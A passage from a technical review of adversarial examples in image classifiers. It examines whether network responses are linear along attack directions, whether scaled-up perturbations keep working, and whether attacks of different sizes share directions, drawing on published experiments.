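Let m be the margin of the clean image. Suppose that the network's margin at distance t along some direction stays within e of the line m − st, where s is positive and e is smaller than m. If the network is wrong at distance t, its margin there is negative, so the line is below e and t is greater than (m − e)/s. Beyond (m + e)/s, the line is below −e, so the network is always wrong. A perturbation that works once therefore also works when multiplied by (m + e)/(m − e) or more, as long as the margin stays within e of the line. If e is a tenth of m, enlarging the perturbation by about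 22% guarantees that it still works. If e is half of m, the guarantee requires tripling the perturbation, and if e is as large as m, the calculation gives no such guarantee.

### The scores of one handwritten 4

The best-known evidence for a linear response is a single plot by Goodfellow and colleagues. They took one MNIST image of a 4 and a maxout network trained without any defence, moved the image in both directions along its FGSM direction, and plotted the ten class scores against ε. These are the scores before the softmax, which turns them into probabilities. The scores are visibly piecewise linear, and they become extreme as ε grows. The network classifies the image correctly when ε is close to zero, but incorrectly over a wide range of ε.

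A maxout network's scores are piecewise linear along any line, however it was trained, so the piecewise linearity in the plot is not a new finding. The plot does show that the bends along this line don't bring the correct answer back. But it covers only one digit, and if only a third of MNIST digits behaved this way, a digit picked at random would still produce such a plot one time in three. The far end of the plot is also weak evidence, because the image there no longer looks like a digit and has no correct answer.

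Goodfellow and colleagues also have indirect evidence from many images. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested them on two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points in input space. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. The deep network's mistakes therefore resemble those of a linear model, though Goodfellow and colleagues grant that linearity doesn't explain all of them. The comparison does not test how the network responds between the clean image and the perturbed one.

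### Very small perturbations

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested the linear account on whole test sets. They start from the class scores of the clean image and assume that every score changes in proportion to ε as the attack moves the image. Write Δⱼ for the lead of the top class over rival j, and rⱼ for the rate at which the attack closes that lead. Rival j overtakes at

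εⱼ = Δⱼ / rⱼ

and the smallest εⱼ over all rivals is the predicted threshold size. This is the linear classifier's formula with the network's local slopes in place of its weights. Cubuk and colleagues compared the predicted threshold with the actual one for every MNIST test image. The two agreed closely where the threshold was small, and the agreement loosened as thresholds grew.

They then used the formula to explain how error grows with ε. They define adversarial error as the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack, and found that for small ε it follows

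adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B

with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, an ℓ2 version of FGSM, and PGD. The explanation takes three steps. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the class that overtakes is the one that started second, so only its lead matters. Next, they replace each image's closing rate with the average rate r. The network is then wrong on exactly those images where the top class leads the second by less than rε. Finally, if the leads are spread evenly near zero, the number of such images is proportional to ε, which gives B = 1. They showed that independent random scores have leads spread this way, and found much the same spread in trained networks.

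The pattern held for linear models, thousands of small MNIST networks, large ImageNet models, and even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. An attack targeting the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability gave a different exponent, between 1.8 and 2.5.

The weakness of this evidence is that it covers only small perturbations. On ImageNet, the power law held for ε below 0.2, which is a fifth of one brightness level and a fortieth of the usual test size of 8. On CIFAR-10 it held up to 1. Even at 0.2, the ImageNet models had already lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. But the images that fail this early are the ones where the top class has the smallest lead over the runner-up, so a linear response over a short distance is enough to change their classification. At larger sizes the error levels off, and Cubuk and colleagues suggest that a different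 mechanism takes over. They attribute adversarial examples to the large number of images on which the top two classes are nearly tied, rather than to linearity.

### ImageNet photographs, out to twice the fooling size

Luo and colleagues tested linearity at perturbation sizes that fool a network. They used three ImageNet networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG). For each photograph x, they looked for the smallest perturbation δ that pushed the correct class out of the network's top five predictions.

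The first test, a very strict one, checks whether a score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If it were, adding δ to the photograph would change the score by exactly the score the network gives δ alone as an image. The two quantities turned out to be unrelated, so a network is not one linear function over all of input space.

In the second test, which stays near the photograph, Luo and colleagues drew a straight line from the correct class's score at x to its score at x + 2δ and measured how far the actual score at x + δ lay from that line. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than in the first test, which supports a nearly straight response out to twice the fooling size. However, the errors in the first test were so large that improving on them is weak evidence, and the second test tracks only the correct class's score, while the margin also depends on the scores of competing classes.

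The score changed more slowly at larger perturbations. Luo and colleagues attribute this to rectified linear units switching off, since a unit that outputs zero no longer responds. Even with this levelling off, a perturbation that already fools the network will still fool it when scaled up, unless the correct class's margin over the others rises back above zero.

The linear response also seems to depend on where in the photograph the perturbation falls. When Luo and colleagues kept only the part of δ that covered the object, accuracy fell almost as much as under the full perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when they kept only the background part. They concluded that the networks respond linearly to small changes in regions where they recognise an object, but may not elsewhere.

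### Thousands of linear pieces

The most direct evidence against linearity comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, which introduces ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every bend in a network's response along a line segment. The response of a network built from rectified linear units bends only where the input to some unit crosses zero. In the first layer, each unit's input changes linearly along the segment, so a one-line equation gives the crossing point. The crossings divide the segment into pieces, and within each piece the inputs to the second layer are linear too. ExactLine repeats this step layer by layer until it has found every piece, including short ones that sampling points along the segment could miss.

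On the segment from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph, three networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 linear pieces. The segment from a test image to its FGSM version also crossed many pieces. If the linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece, the ExactLine results refute it.

Networks' responses also tended to bend more often along FGSM directions than along random ones. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM segment had 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as a random segment. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM segments had no more bends per unit of length than the random ones.

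The paper concedes that requiring a single linear piece is too strict, since the linear explanation would still hold if the gradient stayed roughly constant from piece to piece. Goodfellow and colleagues can hardly have meant a single piece, as their own plot has visible bends. The paper therefore compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each later piece, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%, which the paper takes as further evidence against the linear explanation.

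### Why many bends can still make a nearly straight line

The number of bends doesn't measure their size. A line with a thousand slight bends can be straight for all practical purposes, while the single bend in the one-unit classifier from the start of this report was enough to make scaling up fail completely.

Even the 250% figure is compatible with a nearly straight margin. Suppose the margin starts at 1 with a slope of −10, and its slope then alternates between +15 and −35 on pieces of length 0.001. Each of these slopes differs from the starting slope by 25, or 250%. But each rise relative to the line 1 − 10t lasts only 0.001 before the next piece cancels it, so the margin stays within 0.025 of the line. By the calculation at the start of this section, a perturbation that works is certain to work again once it is about 5% larger.

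A second possibility is that the gradient changes mainly in directions perpendicular to the segment. The score's change along a segment depends only on the gradient's component along it, so if that component stays constant, the response is exactly straight even if the rest of the gradient changes completely. An average error for the whole gradient can't show whether either possibility holds. That requires measuring how far the margin itself departs from a line.

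The ExactLine paper also tests integrated gradients, a method for working out which pixels influenced a prediction by averaging the gradient along a segment. On the network with about 14,000 pieces, the average over some 220 evenly spaced samples was usually within 5% of the exact average, so a good estimate took far fewer samples than there are pieces. However, this segment runs from a black image to a photograph, not along an attack direction.

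A network with random weights shows how a response can bend and still be nearly straight. Suppose the network has 3,072 inputs of typical size 1, one hidden layer of 10,000 rectified linear units, and random weights scaled so that each unit's input also has a typical size of 1. Half the output weights are +1 and half are −1, and the score is the weighted sum of the units' outputs divided by 100, the square root of the number of units. The score's typical size and its gradient's length are then both about 0.7.

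Moving the input a distance of 2 against the gradient lowers the score by about 1.4, twice its typical size, so a positive score will usually turn negative. This step is under 4% of the input's length, which is √3,072, or about 55. It shifts each unit's input by only a few hundredths. About 130 of the 10,000 units were close enough to zero to switch on or off, so the score bends about 130 times along the step. Each of those units contributes so little that the slope changes by only about 2%, and the linear estimate of the step's effect is nearly right. Trained networks don't have the random weights this calculation assumes, so it shows only that a large number of bends doesn't by itself rule out a nearly linear response.

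These results suggest that a trained network may be closest to linear at an intermediate scale. Over very short distances, individual bends in the response can make the gradient a poor guide to how the output changes. Over long distances, units switch off and the perturbation hides the object. In between, the ups and downs may average out, so that a line between two well-separated points describes the response better than the gradient at either one. This would reconcile ExactLine's 250% with Luo and colleagues' second test, since ExactLine used the gradient at a point and Luo and colleagues used two separated points.

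### A direction with a chosen class at every multiple

Neural networks respond nonlinearly along some directions. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) used gradient-based optimisation to find one perturbation P that puts a small picture of an aeroplane in a different chosen class at each multiple. A ResNet50 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes classifies the picture plus P as class 111, the picture plus 2P as class 222, and so on up to class 555 at 5P. In a second example, ten multiples of one perturbation produce ten chosen classes. Perturbations of intermediate length fall in the neighbouring classes, so the effect doesn't depend on exact multiples.

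A linear classifier can also predict several classes in turn along one direction, but only in the order of their scores on the clean image, highest first. Suppose class A has the highest score at one distance and class B has the highest score further out. Then B's score rises relative to A's between those distances. If the scores are linear, it rises at the same relative rate from the start, so B's score is even further below A's on the clean image. Fort chose his classes by their class numbers, which have no obvious connection with the scores. Ten classes in arbitrary order would match the order of their clean-image scores by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, so the scores along these directions are almost certainly not linear.

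In another construction, he optimised two perturbations together so that the plane they span around an image, sampled at 288 points, shows the letters "AGI" in points classified as "laptop" on a background of points classified as "daisy". A straight line across the letter I goes from daisy to laptop and back to daisy. If the class scores were linear, every class would occupy a convex region, so no line could leave a class and return to it.

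These examples are stronger evidence against linearity than against the claim that a perturbation still works when scaled up. In both sequences, every multiple of the perturbation puts the aeroplane or ship in a wrong class, although that class keeps changing. Fort also optimised a perturbation so that its first 60 multiples all made the network classify a picture of a bird as "nematode", and the label stayed the same up to about the 160th multiple. But an attacker could presumably use this method with the original class as the target for 2P, and so build a perturbation P that works but fails when doubled.

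Fort found all these directions by searching for them, and he notes that many of the perturbations are well above the usual 8/255 in ℓ∞ size. They show that such directions exist in a network's input space, but not how often the network responds this way along an ordinary FGSM or PGD direction.

### The local linearity error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use a measure that avoids the trouble with counting bends. For a loss ℓ, they define

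γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

The first term is the actual loss after the perturbation. The other two make up the first-order estimate, which is the clean loss plus the change the gradient predicts. The local linearity error, γ, is the largest gap between the loss and this estimate for perturbations in any direction up to size ε. One sharp bend in the loss can raise γ far more than many slight ones. Like the worst-case loss, γ cannot fall as ε grows, so a network that is nearly linear within 8/255 is at least as close to linear within 4/255.

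The measure has a drawback as a test of the linearity hypothesis, because the loss can be nonlinear even when the scores are linear. For example, if an attack lowers the margin of a two-class linear classifier from 5 to −5, the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007. The first-order estimate is only 0.074, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is confident. So a linear classifier can have a local linearity error of 4.9. Applying the same formula to the margin would avoid this and give the quantity e from the start of this section.

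Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 while training networks against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Robust accuracy also differed between these two groups.

| PGD steps in training | Local linearity error | Robust accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 0.0% |
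| 4 | about 0.1 | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 46.14% |

The networks trained with one or two steps had a jagged loss surface, a case of gradient masking.

Qin and colleagues then trained for linearity directly, using a local linearity regulariser that adds two penalties to the ordinary loss on clean images. One is γ, and the other is |δ·∇ℓ(x)|, the change in loss that the gradient predicts for the perturbation where the first-order estimate is worst. In one experiment they penalised γ alone and used only two gradient steps to find its maximum. The network reached 44.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with two steps reached 0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the full method reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was 6.1%, about the same as adversarial training's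 6.3%, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

### Robust networks are more linear

These results seem to conflict with the linearity hypothesis. If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, making them more linear should make them more vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues expected something similar, and described a tension between models that are linear enough to train easily and models that use nonlinearity to resist attack. The ExactLine results are consistent with those of Qin and colleagues, since networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input.

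An inequality that Qin and colleagues prove removes most of the puzzle. For every perturbation within size ε,

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The first term on the right measures how steep the loss is, and the second measures how far it departs from a straight line. An attack can raise the loss through either term. When both are small, the loss can't change much, so a robust network's loss can be both straight and shallow. An ordinary network, like a linear classifier, can be easy to fool even if its loss is nearly straight, provided the slope is steep compared with the margin.

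Part of the fall in γ may also reflect a flatter loss more than a straighter one. γ is zero when the loss never changes, and it tends to be small when the loss changes little, whatever the loss's shape. Dividing γ by the actual change in loss would separate the two effects. The piece counts don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that robust training removes bends.

Whether a misclassified image stays misclassified as the perturbation grows depends only on how straight the margin is along the attack direction. The margin's steepness determines the size at which misclassification begins. So if robust training does straighten the margin, enlarging a successful perturbation should keep the image misclassified at least as reliably in robust networks as in ordinary ones, within the sizes used in training.

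### How many errors survive scaling up

The most useful measurement would be the share of small adversarial perturbations that still fool the network when an attacker enlarges them. Luo and colleagues, Cubuk and colleagues, and Fort don't report this share, but Luo and colleagues' accuracy figures put a lower limit on it for one perturbation size.

AlexNet had the correct class in its top five for 78.4% of clean photographs. Luo and colleagues scaled every photograph's fooling perturbation to the same size, an average change of 5.3 per pixel on the scale of 0 to 255, and accuracy fell to 11.7%. Some of that 11.7% may be photographs that a smaller perturbation had fooled and that the network got right again at 5.3. Even if all of them were, they would make up only 15% of the 78.4%, so at least 85% of the photographs that AlexNet first got wrong at or below this size were still wrong at it.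 The same calculation gives lower limits between 79% and 89% for the other two networks and for perturbations made with the sign of the gradient.

The true shares are probably higher, because some of the photographs still classified correctly at 5.3 would be misclassified at a larger size. But the figures describe a single size, and some perturbations may have been enlarged a lot to reach it and others hardly at all. The figures also come from undefended networks that are more than a decade old. Testing much larger sizes would not resolve the question either, since Luo and colleagues found that above roughly 15 the perturbations become visible and start to cover the object.

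One could easily test whether attacks keep working when scaled up by taking every image on which a perturbation of size ε fools the network, multiplying that perturbation by 1.5, 2 and 4, and recording whether the network is still wrong. The share of images still misclassified at each multiple, reported separately for ordinary and robust networks, would show at what sizes the scaled-up attacks start to fail.

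## Do attacks of different sizes use the same directions?

A perturbation that still works when scaled up may not be the best attack at the larger size. If the best attacks at every size share a direction, training a network against small attacks also exposes it to the directions of large ones. Otherwise, a larger attack can exploit patterns the network was not trained against.

A nearly straight response along one attack direction can't settle this, because it leaves out every other direction. Linearity in all directions at once nearly would. Suppose that for every perturbation δ up to an ℓ2 size of ε, the margin stays within e of m − g·δ, where g is the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the clean image, with length equal to the rate of fall. A step of length ε along g brings the margin down to m − ε‖g‖ + e or lower. The best perturbation δ* must do at least as well, and the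 margin there is at least m − g·δ* − e. Putting the two together gives g·δ* ≥ ε‖g‖ − 2e, and therefore

cosine between δ* and g ≥ 1 − 2e / (ε‖g‖)

At the threshold size, ε‖g‖ is roughly m. If e is a tenth of m, the cosine of the angle between the best perturbation and g is at least 0.8, so the angle is at most 37°. At twice the threshold size, with the same e, the angle is at most 26°. The two perturbations therefore point in broadly the same direction, though they could be up to 63° apart.

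Most of the evidence for linearity was measured only along the attack's path. The exception is the local linearity error of Qin and colleagues, which covers every direction but applies to the loss rather than the margin. Mądry and colleagues also observed that perturbations lined up less well with the gradient as the allowed size grew.

### Comparing two perturbations of one image

The direct test is to attack one image at two sizes, say 2/255 and 8/255, and compute the cosine between the results:

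cos = δ₁·δ₂ / (‖δ₁‖₂ ‖δ₂‖₂)

A cosine of 1 means two perturbations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even 0.2 would be far more overlap than expected by chance. If both perturbations move every pixel by the full amount, a cosine of 0.2 means they push 60% of the pixels the same way.

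FGSM is no use for this test, because the cosine between its perturbations at different sizes is 1 by construction. PGD can finish in different places even at one size when it starts from random points, so the test needs a baseline from pairs of runs at the same size. If those pairs have a cosine of 0.5, then a cosine of 0.5 between sizes means that size made no difference. Step length also matters. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) found that with some standard step lengths, PGD perturbations stayed well below the permitted size.

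A low cosine doesn't prove that two perturbations have nothing in common. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, doubt that it is the right measure of similarity. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. Park and colleagues moved such patterns sideways and up or down, and they still worked on a fair share of images, although a shift of a few pixels can bring the cosine with the original pattern close to zero. (Ordinary perturbations, made for one image each, fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.)

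It would therefore also help to scale the old perturbation up to the fresh attack's size and report how far each lowers the margin. If the scaled perturbation lowers it 95% as far as the fresh attack does, the change of direction hardly matters, even if the cosine between them is low.

### Attacks on a random share of the inputs

A less direct approach is to restrict the directions an attacker may use. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Godfrey and colleagues let PGD change only a random subset of the inputs and recorded how often it fooled a ResNet50 at a range of perturbation sizes. They did the same with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The success rate fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the inputs.

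When they plotted success against ε, the curves for different subsets had the same shape and differed only in how far they were stretched along the ε axis. With k of the n inputs open to attack, success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ε · (k/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p specifies the norm that measures the perturbation. For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the quantity is ε·k/n. For ℓ2, q is 2 and the quantity is ε·√(k/n), which agrees with the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues for random subspaces. The general rule partly failed for ℓ1.

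A two-class linear classifier gives the same formula. In ℓ∞, an attacker who controls k inputs can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on those inputs. For a random subset, that sum is about k/n of the total, provided the weights aren't concentrated on a few inputs. The attack therefore succeeds when

m < ε · (k/n) · ‖w‖₁

and only ε·k/n is under the attacker's control. In the 784-pixel example, where the threshold size was 0.1, an attacker limited to 196 pixels needs 0.4. For ℓ2, the square root of the sum of squared weights replaces the sum of absolute weights, and a random subset has about √(k/n) of the total.

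Godfrey and colleagues interpret the close fit as evidence that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. It is weaker evidence that attacks of different sizes use the same directions, because they counted successful attacks and did not compare the perturbations. If a classifier's weights changed as the input moved away from the clean image but ‖w‖₁ stayed the same, it would produce the same curves, yet its worst direction would differ between sizes.

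The linear example also shows that successful attacks needn't share a direction. If one attacker can change only the left half of the image and another only the right half, both succeed above ε = 0.2, but the cosine between their perturbations is zero. So the question only makes sense if it is about the best attack at each size or about the set of directions that attacks use.

### Directions that work on many images

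Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for such a stock of directions. They used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, to bring images to the decision boundary. They then measured the boundary's curvature there and averaged it over many images. The most strongly curved directions were associated with particular classes. For example, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, one direction looks like faint diamond-shaped striping, and adding enough of it to a picture of a deer, or of almost anything else, makes the network classify the picture as a frog. Other directions push images out of a class. Flat directions have almost no effect over a wide range of distances.

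The curves of frog score against distance had nearly the same shape for every image, differing mainly in starting height. They tended to rise steadily, so a larger step in such a direction generally works at least as well as a smaller one.

They are not straight lines, however. The frog score rises whether one adds or subtracts the stripes, whereas a linear score would rise one way and fall the other. A direction can therefore work at many perturbation sizes even if the model's response isn't linear, so evidence for shared directions isn't automatically evidence for the linearity hypothesis.

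To test whether standard attacks use these directions, Jetley and colleagues took perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and a universal attack, and measured how much of each perturbation's length lay in various subspaces. For all three attacks, the largest share lay in the subspaces that the network relied on most to classify ordinary images. DeepFool perturbations are smaller than FGSM's and typically much smaller than universal ones, so attacks of quite different sizes seem to draw on the same set of directions.

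This is about as close as the indirect evidence comes to the cosine test, but the comparison changes both the attack method and the perturbation size. Two perturbations in the same subspace can also point in different directions, since random vectors in a 100-dimensional subspace typically have a cosine of only about 0.1.

Jetley and colleagues also measured the share of small perturbations that still fool a network after scaling up, which was missing from the evidence on linearity. They made DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and multiplied each by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. Every perturbation still changed the prediction at every multiple.

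That strongly supports scaling up on an undefended network, with two qualifications. First, the original perturbations were tiny. Their average ℓ2 length was 64, against about 26,800 for the photographs. If pixels run from 0 to 255, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, or about 1.6 when multiplied by ten. Second, "fooled" here means that the prediction changed, so the count includes photographs that AlexNet had wrong from the start (its accuracy was 57.75%).

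The same experiment tested slightly altered directions. Before passing each perturbed photograph to AlexNet, Jetley and colleagues shrank it and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail, including part of the perturbation.

| Width after shrinking | Fooled, unscaled | 2× | 3× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (unchanged) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 32.75% | 77.25% | 88.95% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
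| 150 pixels | 35.55% | 58.35% | 77.90% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 41.65% | 49.25% | 59.95% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

The perturbation is a weaker attack after this blurring, but lengthening it restores most of its effect. Similarly, if blurring removes two thirds of a perturbation's effect on a linear classifier's margin, tripling the perturbation's length restores the full effect. The unscaled rates rise as the blurring gets stronger, so blurring alone probably accounts for some of the changed predictions. Because a larger perturbation can succeed in a worse direction, it is harder to infer from success rates that the directions match.

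### Directions that work on many classifiers

Different models trained on similar data can also share adversarial directions. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) call a direction adversarial for an input if moving the input some distance along it, however large, makes a correct prediction wrong. They prove that if a flat boundary can perfectly separate a two-class training set, one direction (reversed for the other class) is adversarial for every training image and every linear classifier that separates the set.

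That direction comes from the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training images as far from its boundary as possible. A standard result writes its weights as w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with no αᵢ negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Take any other separating classifier, with weights w, constant b and smallest training margin γ. Then

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

The constant b can enter the sum because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Since w·w* is positive, moving along −y·w* lowers the other classifier's margin at a fixed rate, and a long enough step makes the margin negative. All the classifiers are vulnerable in the same direction but have different threshold sizes along it. Under some further conditions, Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of the same data. With high probability, the two classifiers share an adversarial direction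 that works on most of their training images.

They also prove a version for two-layer networks of rectified linear units whose output weights are all non-negative. In such a network, the region for one of the two classes is convex. Moving in the direction from a training image inside that region to a training image of the other class eventually leaves the region, whatever the starting point inside it. Otherwise, the region would contain an endless ray in that direction. A convex region that contains one such ray also contains the parallel ray from each of its points, so it would contain the ray from the first image through the image of the other class, which is impossible because that second image is outside the region.

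These theorems are weaker than they may sound because they don't limit the perturbation's size. The direction in the network proof runs from one real image to another. If those images are a 3 and a 7, following the direction all the way turns the 3 into the real image of a 7.

Charles and colleagues did test attacks of limited size. They trained 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits, and attacked them with PGD at 40 sizes from 0.01 to 0.40. Attacks made on one network often fooled the other networks, and they fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did. Attacks made on linear models fooled other linear models but did only slightly better than noise against the networks.

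This complicates Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for transfer, which is that networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. When both models erred, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Across all the maxout network's errors, these rates were 54.6% and 16.0%. Dividing each model's second rate by its first shows that the softmax classifier erred on about 65% of the images that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network on about 29%.

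The two sets of results are compatible if an attack on a network contains the linear direction and also components specific to networks. Such an attack would fool both kinds of model, while an attack made on a linear model would lack the components that networks respond to most. In that case, the linear direction is only part of a network's vulnerability, and its share could well change with perturbation size. Neither experiment tests whether it does, because neither compares perturbations made at different sizes.

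### Patterns that only larger perturbations can change

One reason to expect the directions to change with attack size comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data called non-robust features. As Park and colleagues summarise the idea, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does under every allowed perturbation. Non-robust features are useful but not robustly useful. They help a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them, often without a person noticing.

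Whether a feature is robust depends on ε, because the definition refers to the allowed perturbations. Suppose an attacker can reverse a faint texture with an ℓ2 change of 0.1, beyond which changing it further has no effect, while reversing the outline of the animal takes a change of nearly 2 in a perpendicular direction. The best attack at ε = 0.1 changes only the texture, while the best attack at ε = 2 changes the texture by 0.1 and the outline by 1.997, so the cosine between the two attacks is 0.05. The texture attack may still fool the network when scaled up, but a defender who has trained only against it has learned almost nothing about the outline attack.

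Park and colleagues ran an experiment, devised by Ilyas and colleagues, that bears on this question. For each training image, they pick a target class at random, perturb the image towards it, and relabel the image with the target. To a person, nearly all the labels now look wrong. They train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new network can beat chance only if the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images. The results below are for a ten-class selection from ImageNet, where chance is 10%.

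| Perturbation must work on | ℓ2 size | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| one image | 3 | 76.6% |
| one image | 6 | 74.5% |
| two images at once | 6 | 57.1% |
| many images (universal) | 6 | 23.2% |

Doubling the size of ordinary perturbations from 3 to 6 made little difference to accuracy. If attacks at size 6 had used much less predictive patterns, accuracy should have dropped. But similar accuracy doesn't mean the patterns are the same, and a factor of two is a narrow range. Park and colleagues did not run the universal version at size 3, so we can't tell from the table whether universal perturbations depend on size.

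Requiring one perturbation to work on two images had a much larger effect than doubling its size. Park and colleagues included the size-3 row to test the simple explanation that a perturbation for two images is like two half-size perturbations sharing a budget. The gap between 76.6% and 57.1% is evidence against it. When magnified, the universal perturbations also contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as the heads of birds or cats, while ordinary ones look like noise. Attacks of the same size can therefore use quite different patterns.

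Another of their experiments is less favourable to the idea that attacks of different sizes share directions. Park and colleagues made a universal perturbation of size 6 against an ordinary network, and its success rate rose on that network and another ordinary one as they scaled it up. It had no effect on a network adversarially trained at size 6 at any scale they tried. To fool the robust network, they needed a new universal perturbation of size 30, which also worked on the ordinary network, even after they scaled it down.

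Robust training seems to have removed the network's response to some directions but not others, so an attacker probably has to find the directions that still work. If training had only moved the decision boundary further away along the old directions, enlarging the old perturbation should eventually have fooled the network.

### When the perturbation changes what the image shows

Those remaining directions tend to be recognisable to people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from random noise and follow the gradient towards a chosen class until the network assigns that class a probability above 90%. The result still looks like noise with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but with a network that has 71% robust accuracy, a few classes yield recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

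For a network like that, a large enough push towards "dog" may start to make the picture look like a dog. If an attacker keeps pushing a picture of a cat in such a direction, "dog" eventually stops being a mistake. This limits the sizes that can be compared, much as the uniform grey square does on MNIST for changes above 0.5. Above the limit, the perturbed picture is no longer an adversarial example, even though the definition based on norms still counts it as one. Ordinary networks are less affected, because large perturbations against them needn't resemble anything.

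### How many directions lead to an error?

Salvatore and colleagues also measured how much of image space a network confidently assigns to each class. They collected many images made from noise in this way and computed

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th of their principal directions. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is zero elsewhere, the formula gives k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class gave about 10. For an ImageNet network it gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528. They call the mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network's version of "cat" contains exponentially many images that no person would call a cat. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but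 it was still around 250 for the most robust ones.

In this picture, a very large number of perturbations succeed at any size, so two runs of PGD at different sizes could easily find different ones. We would then expect the cosine similarity between them to be low, even where the smaller perturbation still works when scaled up.

The dimension alone can't establish this, however. A two-class linear classifier gives each class a region with all 3,072 dimensions, yet it has the same worst direction at every perturbation size. Part of the measured dimension may also come from the method. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and images that need only a small change to reach the class will keep most of that variation.

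Salvatore and colleagues also object to the linear account because PGD beats FGSM, and this objection bears more directly on directions. FGSM uses the direction that raises the loss fastest for very small perturbations. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way, which would gain nothing if that direction were also the best one at full size. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest PGD attack lowered accuracy about 10 percentage points further than FGSM did. So for at least about a tenth of the test images, some perturbation within 8/255 fools the network but a full FGSM step does not. Some of these images may need only a shorter step in the same direction, and others may involve a switch between rival classes, which happens even in linear classifiers. The rest need a direction that the gradient at the clean image does not give.

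## Does robustness trained at one size hold at other sizes?

If a classifier's margin on an input is large enough to withstand attacks of size ε, it also withstands all smaller attacks, but larger ones may succeed, even if they point in the same direction. In a two-class linear classifier, for example, the worst attack on an input has the same direction at every size. If the threshold for misclassifying that input is 0.1, the classifier withstands the attack at size 0.09 but not at 0.11.

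A network trained against large perturbations can do worse against small ones than a network trained at the small size. Training at the largest size an attacker could use would cover smaller attacks if the resulting classifier withstood that size on every input, but on natural images it falls far short of this. The classifier still fails on some inputs, and the training size affects which inputs those are and which patterns the classifier relies on. This happens even in PGD training at one fixed size, which avoids the failures specific to FGSM training.

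### How the training size changes a linear classifier

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study logistic regression trained by gradient descent on the worst ℓ∞ perturbations of size c. They assume that some linear classifier withstands size c on every training example. The weights then keep growing, but their direction converges to the unit-length w that maximises

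min over i of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − c‖w‖₁

This is the smallest margin left on the training set after the worst attack. Feng and Paudice's proof holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof by Li and colleagues required exponentially small training steps. Because the expression for this margin includes the perturbation size c, training at different sizes can produce different classifiers.

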